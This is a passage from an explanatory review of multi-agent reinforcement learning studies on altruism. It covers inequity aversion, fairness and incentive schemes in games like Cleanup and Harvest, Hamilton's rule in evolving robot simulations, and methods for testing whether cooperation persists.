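Hughes and colleagues also built three small games based on the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

| Game | What the button does | Which agents pressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | moves all the agent's uneaten apples to the other room | guilty |
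| Give apples | adds apples to the other room at no cost to the agent | guilty |
| Take apples | removes the richer agent's uneaten apples, with no gain to the one who presses | envious |

Selfish agents never pressed the button, as theory predicts. A guilty agent that presses it in Dictate apples is clearly altruistic, because it gives up reward that the other agent cannot return. In Give apples the agent loses nothing by giving, so its gift isn't altruistic. An envious agent in Take apples lowers another agent's reward for no material gain, which is spite.

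Hughes and colleagues compare these results with human behaviour in dictator game experiments, where most people give between 10% and 50%. The original formula with a single β doesn't explain most of this range. With ten apples, an agent that keeps k of them, where k is at least 5, values the result at k − β(2k − 10). This increases with k if β is below 0.5 and decreases if β is above 0.5. Unless β is exactly 0.5, the agent will therefore keep everything or give exactly half, and will never choose to give 20%. The button games, where an agent can eat some apples before giving away the rest, show that the preference produces giving, but not that it produces the amounts people give.

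### Adding concern for the total

Inequity aversion penalises differences but doesn't reward an agent for making everyone better off by the same amount. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two concerns. For two agents, their formula is

u = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the rewards each agent collects from now on, s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls fairness. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values put more emphasis on equality. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as the setting where agents ignore inequality, but in its own formula that setting is ρ = 1.)

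In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. To an agent with these settings, an even split of 100 points is worth 50, getting nothing while its partner gets 100 is worth about 17, and getting all 100 itself is worth about 0.24. These agents therefore care more about their partner's reward than their own. With two agents, s = 0.5 would be enough to make each agent's interest the same as the group's.

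The researchers trained pairs of agents ten times for 50,000 episodes, in a harder version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Preference | Collective return per episode | Cleaning actions per episode | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Equal concern | 180 | 280 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 170 | 2 of 10 |
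| Selfish | 120 | 180 | 0 of 10 |

Even among selfish agents, one of the two did almost all the cleaning.

The result for equal concern is surprising. These agents' reward was the average of what the pair earned, so behaving like the agents in the top row would have raised it from 90 to 155. They failed to learn the behaviour that was best under their own reward, so the result can't be explained by too little concern for each other.

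Wei and colleagues also varied concern for others and concern for fairness separately. When they increased concern for others by lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned the river more, but at the lowest values the work and the rewards became very unequal. Increasing concern for fairness by lowering ρ made the division of both more equal but had no significant effect on the total amount of cleaning.

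In Harvest, pairs with the combined preference (s = 0.3, ρ = 0.6) earned about 720 points per episode. Pairs with equal concern earned 580, selfish pairs 490, and inequity-averse pairs 430. Sufficiently altruistic agents stopped depleting the apples. Fairness had little effect in groups of five until ρ was as low as −10, and even then it didn't prevent depletion entirely. This makes sense because agents that strip the map together can end up with equal rewards. The selfish pair had the most equal rewards, with an equality score of 0.99.

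The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so the ranking could be partly luck. The ranking also appears to conflict with Hughes and colleagues' finding that inequity aversion improved cooperation in Harvest. But Hughes and colleagues used five agents, and the improvement depended mostly on envious agents fining others. Wei and colleagues say that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. If the inequity-averse pairs also stopped fining each other, envy could not have improved cooperation in this way.

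### Proportional fairness

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, use another way to combine the total with fairness. Each agent tries to maximise

log Vᵢ + λ × (sum over the other agents j of log Vⱼ)

where V is an agent's expected discounted reward and λ is the weight on others. With logarithms, what matters is the percentage by which a reward changes. One more apple for an agent with 10 counts about as much as ten more for an agent with 100.

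For the prisoner's dilemma, Xu and colleagues define the required level of altruism as the lowest λ at which neither of two cooperators gains by defecting. With T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for being exploited, this is

λ = (log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

The formula requires positive payoffs, so it can't handle an S of 0. Adding the same amount to every payoff gets round this without changing what selfish agents would do, but it changes the result:

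| Payoffs | λ needed when facing a cooperator | λ needed when facing a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2, 1 with logarithms | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 with logarithms | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 without logarithms | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The last column adds a check that their definition doesn't require. When payoffs are small, an agent with λ = 0.4 will cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector, so a pair can still get stuck in mutual defection. The reason is similar to the one for inequity aversion, which makes an agent reluctant to exploit a poorer partner but also reluctant to help a richer one.

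Xu and colleagues tested proportional fairness on seven agents in Cleanup, each with its own neural networks, in short episodes of 100 steps. When all agents gave others' results full weight (λ = 1), they ate about 120 apples per episode. Agents that maximised the plain total ate about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, which indicates a very unequal distribution.

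As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, agents that tried to maximise the total reward achieved a lower total than agents with a different goal. Xu and colleagues explain that each agent maximising the total learns from a reward that includes what six others earn, most of which doesn't depend on its own actions. If the seven rewards vary independently by similar amounts, their sum is about 2.6 times as noisy as one agent's reward. The noise makes it harder for an agent to learn which actions help, and it may get a high reward while doing nothing useful.

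This also explains why more concern for others wasn't always better. With proportional fairness and the more stable of two learning algorithms, groups did best at λ = 0.7 and worst at λ = 1. They also harvested less at λ = 0.2 than at λ = 0.7, apparently because they were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. With the other algorithm, groups did best at λ = 0.5, but the results fluctuated a lot. Xu and colleagues note that seven agents were too few to strain the apple supply in this version, so proportional fairness might do less well when food is scarce.

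### Matching the preference to the world

| Preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement if most agents have it | small improvement, even if all have it |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement from one agent in five, with heavy losses to fines |
| Concern for a partner's reward | more cleaning | less depletion |
| Fairness added to that concern | same amount of cleaning, shared more evenly | little effect |
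| Proportional fairness | about three times the apples of agents that maximise the total | not tested |

Hughes and colleagues convincingly explain the first two rows. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the agents that are behind. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive to it. In Harvest, cooperating means not eating certain apples, and whether this reduces an agent's guilt depends on the changing arrangement of apples. A fine gives a much clearer signal because it comes right after the overeating.

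The effects of guilt and envy also depend on what agents learn first. Free-riders feel guilt only when they are ahead of cooperators, so some agents must cooperate early. In Cleanup some do, because nobody eats until someone cleans. Envious agents learn to fine others only if there is already something to punish, as in Harvest, where agents learn to overeat before they learn restraint.

### Paying others to cooperate

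Payments can change behaviour without making the recipient care about others. Suppose that, in the standard prisoner's dilemma, each agent pays the other 2.5 whenever the other cooperates. An agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 if it cooperates, because the two payments cancel out, and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 if it defects. An agent facing a defector gets 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A selfish agent now does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and the payments don't reduce the pair's total reward.

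*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to set up such incentives. In gifting (Lupu and Precup, 2020), agents have an extra action that rewards another agent, and they must learn when to use it. In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO; Yang and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns a function that sets the rewards it gives others based on what they do. LIO assumes that agents can see everything. According to Wei and colleagues, LIO leads to a near-optimal division of labour.

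Li and colleagues' agents learn what share of their reward to give away. With three agents, one might keep 60% of its own reward and receive 20% of each of the others', so it would learn from 0.6r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.2r₃. This follows the general formula, but the agents learn the weights instead of the designer setting them. The method uses these shares to represent each agent's role, and Li and colleagues report that it produced a stable division of labour.

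In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Under Altmann and colleagues' rules, two cooperators each gain 2x. If only one agent cooperates, it gains x and the defector loses x. For cooperation to be the best choice whatever the other agent does, x must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3, where P is the payoff for mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, x must be at least 1. When both agents cooperate, both gain and neither pays, so the tokens aren't real payments between them. The protocol adds the extra reward, so experimenters should leave it out when they report collective return.

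### Payments that adjust to changing rewards

A token of fixed value can become too small. If every payoff in the game is multiplied by ten, the temptation to defect is also ten times as large, and x must be at least 10. Altmann and colleagues therefore developed Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), which works in three steps:

1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected tells its neighbours the reward it got.
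2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

If a defector gets 5 from a partner that has been averaging 0, the difference is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 5:

| | Both cooperate | Cooperator facing a defector | Defector facing a cooperator | Both defect |
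|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| MATE with x = 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| DRIVE after repeated exploitation | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With these payoffs, cooperation is always better under DRIVE, even if all the rewards are multiplied by the same number. However, the full swap happens only after repeated exploitation. If the partner has been averaging about 3, a first defection produces a difference of only about −2, which leaves the defector with about 3, the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows as the partner's average falls.

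The researchers compared the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. Each had 20 runs of 4,000 training epochs. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger worlds. DRIVE did slightly better in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE did slightly better in Harvest.

The methods differed once rewards changed during training. In one test rewards gradually rose to about five times their original size, in another they shrank to about 2%, and in a third they started at ten times the original size and rose in steps. DRIVE learned to cooperate about as well as before in all three. In a fourth test, where rewards rose and fell repeatedly, DRIVE's cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with gradually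 rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than ordinary learners without any incentives. LIO stayed cooperative only in the four-agent Coin Game.

The minimum token size explains only some of MATE's failures. When rewards shrank, a token of 1 stayed above the minimum, but cooperation still declined. Altmann and colleagues' analysis of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain this decline.

DRIVE also depends on agents taking part honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could undermine it, but argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding messages, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. This seems too optimistic for two agents. Under the formula, a defector that sends no requests and ignores those it receives keeps its full reward of 5 against a cooperator. If it cooperated instead, it would get 3, and the exchange would add nothing. Selfish agents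 would therefore have a reason to opt out if they could, so DRIVE works more like a compulsory transfer than a voluntary one.

### Who pays the payers?

The same problem affects voluntary payments. In the example with payments of 2.5, an agent that keeps its money after its partner has cooperated saves 2.5. Paying is therefore itself altruistic and needs an explanation. The same is true of punishment if it lowers the punisher's own reward, as with the second-order free-riders described earlier.

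Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that cooperation based on learned incentives repeatedly rose and collapsed as agents learned to let others do the rewarding and punishing. In their ten-agent game, a contributor gives up 1 to add 3 to a common pool, which all participants share equally. A defector takes a share without contributing, and a non-participant gets a fixed 1.

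If all ten take part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of the 3 it adds, so agents learn to defect. Once most defect, the pool is nearly empty and staying out is better. But when nobody else takes part, an agent that contributes gets the whole 3, a net gain of 2, so contributing becomes attractive again. The learners went through this cycle in all three runs.

Dong and colleagues then added punishers, which contribute and also give up 0.35 points to fine each defector 2 points. Ordinary contributors benefit from the punishment without giving up those points, so learning favours them over punishers whenever there are defectors. The punishers disappear, defection returns, and no starting mixture of strategies leads to lasting cooperation. When punishers also fined contributors that didn't punish, some starting mixtures led to stable cooperation, and one of three simulated runs reached it.

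They propose homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with one another, as the solution. They encourage agents that behave alike in the environment to also reward and punish alike. In the small game, contributors and punishers both contribute, so the smaller of the two groups switches to the other's behaviour with a probability of 0.2. This again made stable cooperation possible, from a wider range of starting mixtures than fining non-punishers did. The result held under 20% changes to the main parameters.

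For longer games, each agent learns one set of values for its ordinary actions and another for rewarding and punishing others. The second set takes into account the environment's rewards and what the agent gives up to reward or punish others, but not the rewards and punishments it receives from them. If it included those, agents could learn to exchange rewards endlessly without doing anything useful. Dong and colleagues report stable cooperation in public goods and commons dilemmas.

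Homophily protects punishment only once enough agents punish. If most contributors don't, the same pressure makes the remaining punishers stop. Because the designers added homophily to the training, it also doesn't explain why a selfish agent would start punishing.

Envy avoids the second-order problem in another way. In Hughes and colleagues' work, the punisher loses 1 point per hit, but a hit also reduces an envious agent's penalty for being behind, and that reduction can be worth more than the lost point. This is a better explanation than Dong and colleagues' claim that punishment in that work harms only the agent being punished.

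### Has the altruism been assumed?

The main objection to all this work is that a designer who writes altruism into the reward has assumed what the experiment was supposed to explain. Hughes and colleagues make this point about training agents on the group's total reward, which they say "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". But the objection also applies to their guilty agents, because guilt is a concern for those who are worse off. It applies even more to Wei and colleagues' agents, which give their partner's reward more than twice the weight of their own.

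It applies less to envy in Harvest. When one agent in five is envious, the designer has changed only that agent's reward, and the other four learn restraint while remaining selfish. However, they learn it to avoid fines, so their restraint is at most repaid altruism, and the envious agent's motive isn't altruistic.

The usual reply is that these experiments still show how much concern for others each environment requires. That is reasonable to measure, and the self-interest level is a careful attempt to do so. The experiments also show what kind of concern agents need and how many of them must have it, which nobody could have predicted from the rules of Cleanup or Harvest.

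But the amounts are hard to interpret on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the concern needed to stop an agent exploiting a cooperator ranges from 0.29 to 0.67, depending on whether the designer uses logarithms and where the payoffs start. A guilt level of 0.05 can be strong or weak depending on how slowly the running totals fade. When agents with equal concern earn less in total than agents with a fairness preference, the shortfall reflects how well they learned, since equal concern already makes the group's interest their own. A claim that "Cleanup requires a concern of 0.7" would mean little without the exact formula, learning algorithm and group size.

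The reply is strongest when a researcher compares environments using the same formula and algorithm, or tests whether a preference is needed at all. A researcher could test this by removing the preference after training and letting the agents keep learning from their own rewards. If they went on helping, the preference would only have helped them discover behaviour that benefits them. If they stopped, their altruism would have depended on the concern that the designer added. Neither result would explain where that concern comes from, which is why some researchers let the reward function evolve.

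## Letting altruism evolve over generations

An agent trained on its own reward tends to unlearn any altruism that leaves it worse off. Natural selection doesn't depend on what an individual learns, so a tendency to help can spread even if it harms every individual that has it, as long as copies of the genes behind it become more common.

Simulations can combine learning and selection on two timescales. During its life, an agent learns to get more of what it finds rewarding. Over generations, selection changes what agents find rewarding by copying the reward functions of successful agents with small random changes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as an inner loop of learning and an outer loop of evolution, which together take a great deal of computation. The idea long predates deep learning. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal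 Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes a version that Ackley and Littman published in 1991. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one with fixed weights that produced the rewards and another that chose the actions and kept learning.

Most evolutionary experiments on altruism are simpler. Their agents inherit their behaviour and never learn, so any altruism evolves without reinforcement learning.

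### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping should spread. Let c be the number of offspring the helper loses, b the number the recipient gains, and r the relatedness between them. The gene spreads if

rb > c

Suppose that 100 animals with a rare helping gene each give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. The helpers lose 100 offspring in total, and their siblings gain 300. Since r is 1/2 for full siblings, about half of those siblings also carry the gene, so carriers gain 150 offspring and lose 100. If the animals helped cousins instead, for whom r is 1/8, carriers would gain only 37.5 offspring and the gene would decline.

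Relatedness measures how much more often than chance the recipient carries the same gene, so applying the rule doesn't require a family tree. Suppose half the agents in a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3 always help and half never do, and each agent meets a copy of itself in 40% of encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. Helpers then receive help 70% of the time and earn 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 on average. The others receive help 30% of the time and earn 0.9, so helpers leave more offspring. Relatedness r is the difference between 70% and 30%, or 0.4, which is above c/b = 1/3. If agents met copies only 20% of the time, helpers would earn 0.8 and the others 1.2.

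In the first case, a single helper that stopped helping would earn 2.1 instead of 1.1, so a self-interested learner would stop. Selection can still preserve helping, because an agent that inherits selfishness mostly meets others that have inherited it too. This is why evolutionary simulations are the main source of evidence for altruism that isn't repaid.

### Robots that share food

Biologists have trouble testing the rule quantitatively because they can rarely measure b and c in animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by setting both values in a physics simulation of small wheeled robots.

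Eight robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of c or let the other seven robots split a reward of b. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and a separate gene set the strength of each connection. Each population had 200 such groups, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes, with mutations, to the next generation.

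The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. To get a relatedness of about 0.5, for example, they grouped six copies of one robot with one copy each of two others. Two robots picked at random from this group are identical with probability 30/56, or 0.54. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

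At the start, robots shared about half of the items they delivered. They evolved to share nearly everything when r was greater than c/b, and almost nothing when it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed at about half on average but varied widely between populations. The rule implies this, since selection then favours neither behaviour and the level of sharing changes by chance.

In Waibel and colleagues' formula, a robot's score included only the food it kept and its share of what others gave away. They call this score "inclusive fitness", but it didn't reward a robot for its relatives' success, so they hadn't written altruism into it. The robots also had no memory and couldn't return favours, so a robot that shared an item permanently gave up c.

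Mathematical derivations of the rule often assume that each mutation has only a small effect. The rule still predicted the outcome in the robot experiment, even though 40% of single mutations in one condition changed foraging performance by more than 25%. However, the experiment kept another common assumption, that b and c don't depend on what the other robots do. Robots also competed with the whole population for places in the next generation. If they had competed mainly with their relatives, helping those relatives would have been worth less.

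In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory evolved in pairs. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, while those paired with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping and did so less often than they would have by accident.

### Parents that feed their young

Waibel and colleagues decided which robots were related and which reproduced. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) let both depend on what happened in the simulation. They placed 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100 × 100 grid and let them live, reproduce and die for 500,000 steps without resetting the world. The agents had no score to maximise. An agent died when its energy ran out, and if it had at least 85 units, it could use 30 to produce one offspring with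 a slightly mutated copy of its network. The network didn't change during an agent's life, so these agents didn't learn either.

An agent could also feed the agent in front of it by giving up 20 units of energy, the amount in one plant. This was two-thirds of the energy needed to produce another offspring, and the feeder got nothing back. Agents could see which neighbours were infants and which were their own offspring.

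To vary b, the researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from each plant or by making some of their attempts to eat or move fail. They ran 20 simulations at each setting. The more an infant benefited from being fed, the more feeding evolved, and the more often parents chose their own offspring over other agents they were facing. The estimated benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding.

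That estimate probably exaggerates the benefit. It compares the lifespans of infants that received food from another agent with those of infants that didn't, but an infant that dies early has less time to be fed. Even if feeding did no good, the fed infants would have lived longer on average.

In one further set of simulations, the researchers removed the signal that identified an agent's own offspring, and in another they had infants appear at random places instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the relationship between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it much more. A parent that can't recognise its offspring will still often feed it by feeding whichever infant is nearby, but the ability to recognise it is of little use if it is born far away.

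Whether this counts as altruism depends on the definition. The parent never gets back the energy it loses by helping. But biologists who measure fitness by an individual's own offspring can classify parental care as a way of reproducing rather than a sacrifice. The robots' sharing is a clearer case of altruism because it lowered their own chances of reproducing.

### Restraint where greed leads to extinction

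Altruism can also evolve because groups without it run out of food. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche simulated 100 robots that each burned one unit of energy per step and lived off 800 food items. A robot could take up to 50 units from an item, and the more it took, the longer the item needed to grow back. Again the robots were not scored. They continually sent slightly mutated copies of their genes to others nearby, and at the end of each lifetime, a robot replaced its genes with a set picked at random from those it had received. Genes therefore survived only if the robots carrying them stayed active and met others.

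The researchers varied how long an item took to grow back after a robot had eaten all of it, from 25 steps to 400, with 600 runs at each of 16 settings. Below 100 steps, the typical robot ate almost everything it had room for. From 100 steps upwards, robots consistently left some food they had room for, although the amount didn't keep rising as regrowth took longer.

Under these rules, restraint doesn't make the arena produce more food. At the harshest setting, an item is unavailable for 400 steps after a robot takes 50 units, and for 80 steps after a robot takes 10. Five small meals therefore make it unavailable for as long as one large meal. The 800 items can supply at most 100 units per step, which is what 100 robots burn. Restraint probably helps by spreading the food over more robots, some of which would otherwise run out of energy.

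More altruism wasn't always better for the group. In one test, each robot compared three sets of genes it had received and kept the one most similar to its previous set. This favoured relatives and roughly doubled the amount of food that robots left, but fewer robots stayed active. In another test, the researchers suddenly halved the regrowth time for robots that had evolved at the harshest setting. Robots became greedier, and for a while more of them survived. Then restraint increased again and fewer survived. Montanier and Bredeche can't fully explain this, but it means that evolution didn't settle on the level of altruism at which the most robots survived.

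In their later study, *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, Montanier and Bredeche started with an easy world and made it steadily harsher until the robots died out. While conditions were easy, the robots ate all the food they had room for. Once conditions worsened, they soon began leaving about 5 units per meal and stayed at roughly that level. The researchers compared them with robots that always had to leave 5 units and robots that always had to leave 40. Populations that left 5 were the most likely to survive at first, but those that left 40 did better once regrowth took more than about 4,000 steps. Populations whose restraint could evolve were almost never the worst of the three.

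Kin selection (the spread of behaviour that helps relatives) should work better where robots stay close to home. When the researchers tested evolved robots in identical conditions, those that had always left 40 units of food did cover less ground than those that had left 5. But in their median run, the more altruistic robots circled in one area, where they may have returned to eat the food they had left, so they may have benefited from some of their own restraint. Neither study measured how much better a robot would have done if it alone had stopped holding back.

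### Evolving what learners find rewarding

Wang and colleagues combined learning with evolution. Their 50 agents learned by reinforcement learning in Harvest, where helping means leaving apples unpicked, and in Cleanup, where it means cleaning the river. Hughes and colleagues had obtained cooperation in these environments by adding an aversion to inequality to the agents' reward. Wang and colleagues tested whether evolution could replace that design.

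Each agent learned from its own environmental reward plus an extra reward u, which came from a small neural network:

u = v₁ × max(0, x₁) + v₂ × max(0, x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are each a weighted sum of all five players' recent earnings, plus a constant. Evolution set the weights and constants as well as v₁ and v₂. Recent earnings were running totals, like those of Hughes and colleagues, that faded by 2.5% per step, so even a small weight could matter.

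The agents played in groups of five, with 500 episodes running in parallel. An agent's fitness was its average environmental return, including fines, over roughly the last thousand episodes. The extra reward therefore affected learning but didn't count towards reproduction. Successful agents passed on their reward networks with small mutations. They also passed on what they had learned, which animals can't do genetically.

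Under random matching, the program drew players from the population at random. Under assortative matching, it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking was based on the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, agents ranked higher if they had earned less than their group's average. In a third design, agents met at random, but all five players in an episode used the same reward network. These networks evolved separately from the agents, and a network's fitness was the total return of the group that used it.

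| Matching | Reward network | What selection favours in the network | Group return in Cleanup | Group return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | none | – | 0 | 400 |
| random | one per agent | the agent's own return | no better | moderately better |
| assortative | none | – | no better | no better |
| assortative | one per agent | the agent's own return | very high | very high |
| random | shared by the group | the group's total return | very high | very high |

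A group in Harvest gets 400 points when everybody picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues plot the higher returns as curves without giving the figures, but the shared networks did about as well as the hand-written inequality aversion.

Hamilton's rule explains why individual networks stayed largely selfish under random matching. Suppose a network makes an agent clean, so that the agent loses 10 apples and each of the other four players gains 10. Those four are no more likely than anyone else to carry a similar network, so relatedness (r) is about zero. The cleaner's fitness falls by 10 while its competitors' fitness rises, and selection removes the network. If the whole group shares the network, the same act raises the group's total by 30, so selection favours the network. Wang and colleagues compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread according to how well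 it serves the groups that follow it.

Matching cooperators with one another had no effect without a reward network, probably because an agent learns from rewards within the current episode, but cleaning gets it better partners only in later ones. Selection operates over many episodes, so it can favour a reward network that makes cleaning immediately rewarding.

Selection also adjusted the agents' learning rates and how strongly training encouraged them to explore, which could affect cooperation without changing what they valued. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) let only exploration evolve, in a public goods game whose players reproduced and died while learning. Depending on the payoffs, exploration rose, fell or settled at an intermediate level. Wang and colleagues' comparison controls for the evolution of learning settings,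 because the agents without reward networks could evolve the same settings and still did badly.

The evolved preferences differed between the two worlds. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents there only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs. With weights like these, the network can produce a reward that rises while others do moderately well and falls once they take too much. For example, 0.1 × max(0, x) − 0.3 × max(0, x − 4) is 0.4 when x is 4 but zero when x is 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a reward like this to stop agents from overeating, though they don't test that explanation.

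Agents in groups with shared networks also earned nearly equal amounts in Harvest. Earnings in Cleanup tended to be less equal, even when the total was high. A second version of the reward network, which used the rewards agents expected in future instead of those they had recently received, was less successful and less stable. Agents had to learn to predict rewards accurately before this version was useful.

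The main weakness of the shared network is that its designers chose to select it on the group's return. Hughes and colleagues had objected that training agents on the group's total reward assumes away the problem, and the same objection applies to selecting networks on the group's return. The experiment still supports the weaker claim that selection on groups can produce a preference that makes individual learners cooperate. But it introduced sharing and group selection together, so it can't separate their effects. Selecting individual networks on the group's return would show whether sharing was necessary.

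Assortative matching also depended on the designers, whose program measured each agent's cooperativeness, so no agent could fake it. In Harvest, an agent that was simply bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative as well. The error bands in the published curves show variation between agents in the population, so they don't indicate how much the outcome would vary across repeats of the experiment.

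### Using relatedness as a training reward

Evolving a reward function takes many generations. A shortcut is to write down the reward that evolution should favour and train agents on it directly. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* proposed this in 2020. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of artificial genes and train it on

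own reward + h × other agent's reward

where h is the share of genes that the two agents have in common. If two agents share three of four genes, each values the other's reward at three-quarters of its own.

In the first experiment, 64 Q-learners each had six genes with two variants per gene, and every possible combination occurred once. The agents could tell their partners apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with partners for which h was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the added term, they all defected.

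This result follows almost directly from the reward. An agent that helps loses c and gains h × b, so a competent learner has to follow Hamilton's rule and help when h × b exceeds c. The agents have an altruistic preference (the λ of earlier sections) whose strength depends on the partner. Nothing evolves in the experiment, so it can't show that selection would produce such a preference.

The measure h also differs from the relatedness in Hamilton's rule, and using it makes agents much more generous than kin selection would. Two random strings of these genes share half their genes on average, so h averages 0.5 between strangers, even though their relatedness is zero. With c = 1 and b = 3, an agent trained on h would help anyone that shares at least three of its six genes, which is 42 of the 64 agents, counting itself. If it were trained instead on relatedness measured relative to the population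 average, which is 2h − 1, it would help only the seven that share at least five.

In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise their partners and used one strategy for everyone. They lived in eight genetically uniform communities, and cooperation increased when fewer links ran between communities. Some agents cooperated even without the added reward. Since they learned only from immediate payoffs, defecting was always better for them, so they had probably stopped exploring before they found this out. Rosseau and colleagues plan to test the idea in a larger world where agents forage, fight and reproduce. (Engineers have also programmed robot teams to apply a version of Hamilton's rule when deciding whether to help, as in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic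 Altruism* (2026), but those robots neither evolve the rule nor learn it.)

### What kinship and partner choice have in common

For partner choice, the condition for helping was (q₁ − q₀) × b > c, where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of encounters in which helpers and non-helpers receive help. In the population of copies described above, q₁ − q₀ equals r, so this condition is Hamilton's rule. In both cases, altruism spreads because of assortment, which means that helpers receive help more often than non-helpers do.

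Assortment is possible only if agents differ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) shows this for learners that adjust their probability of cooperating towards whatever earns more. With random matching, they all end up defecting. Certain rules for keeping or leaving partners increase cooperation, but only if the starting population is varied enough. When agents play just two rounds before they update, cooperation increases only if the benefit b is more than 4c, even in the most varied population possible, where half always cooperate and half always defect. With more rounds, a smaller benefit is enough.

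Under partner choice, if an altruist stops helping, other agents stop inviting it or retaliate, so its earlier help was benefiting it in return. With kinship, a robot in a group of clones still receives food from the others after it stops sharing, which shows that they weren't feeding it in exchange for its help. The earlier test of replacing one helper with a defector can distinguish kinship from partner choice if it runs long enough for other agents to respond.

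Wang and colleagues' two successful designs would probably give different results in this test. Under assortative matching, an agent that stops cleaning drops in the ranking and has worse partners in its next episode, so cleaning may increase its own reward over time even though the agent can't learn this. Under random matching with a shared network, an agent's future partners don't depend on what it does. A cleaner gains only its share of the extra apples and any benefit from how its current partners respond. If that is less than it could have gained by picking apples instead, its altruism lowers its total environmental reward, although its evolved reward network may still make cleaning worthwhile to it.

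## Testing whether altruism lasts

Partner choice, added concern for others and selection on shared reward networks have each produced helpful agents in at least one simulation. To test whether the agents keep helping, a researcher can train them for longer, repeat the run with different random seeds, add a selfish newcomer, introduce unfamiliar partners and change the environment. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, because adding a newcomer reveals little about a group that would have stopped cooperating anyway.

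Before and after each change, the researcher should record how often each agent helps and how much reward it gives up by helping. If a change gives agents a net reward for cleaning the river, they may clean more without giving up any reward.

### Training for longer

The simplest test is to continue training without lowering the learning rate or the amount of exploration. Altruism fails this test if helping declines or repeatedly collapses and recovers.

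How long a simulation must run depends on how the agents learn. Suppose an agent without memory has come to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, earning 3 points a round. Its estimate for defecting is still 1, left over from when both agents defected, although defecting would now earn 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate rises above 3 only after the agent has tried defecting 69 times. If 1% of its moves are random and half of those are defections, this takes about 13,800 rounds, and until then the agent looks like a stable altruist. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 1,400 rounds. A researcher can do this calculation in advance, which is safer than stopping when the learning curve looks flat.

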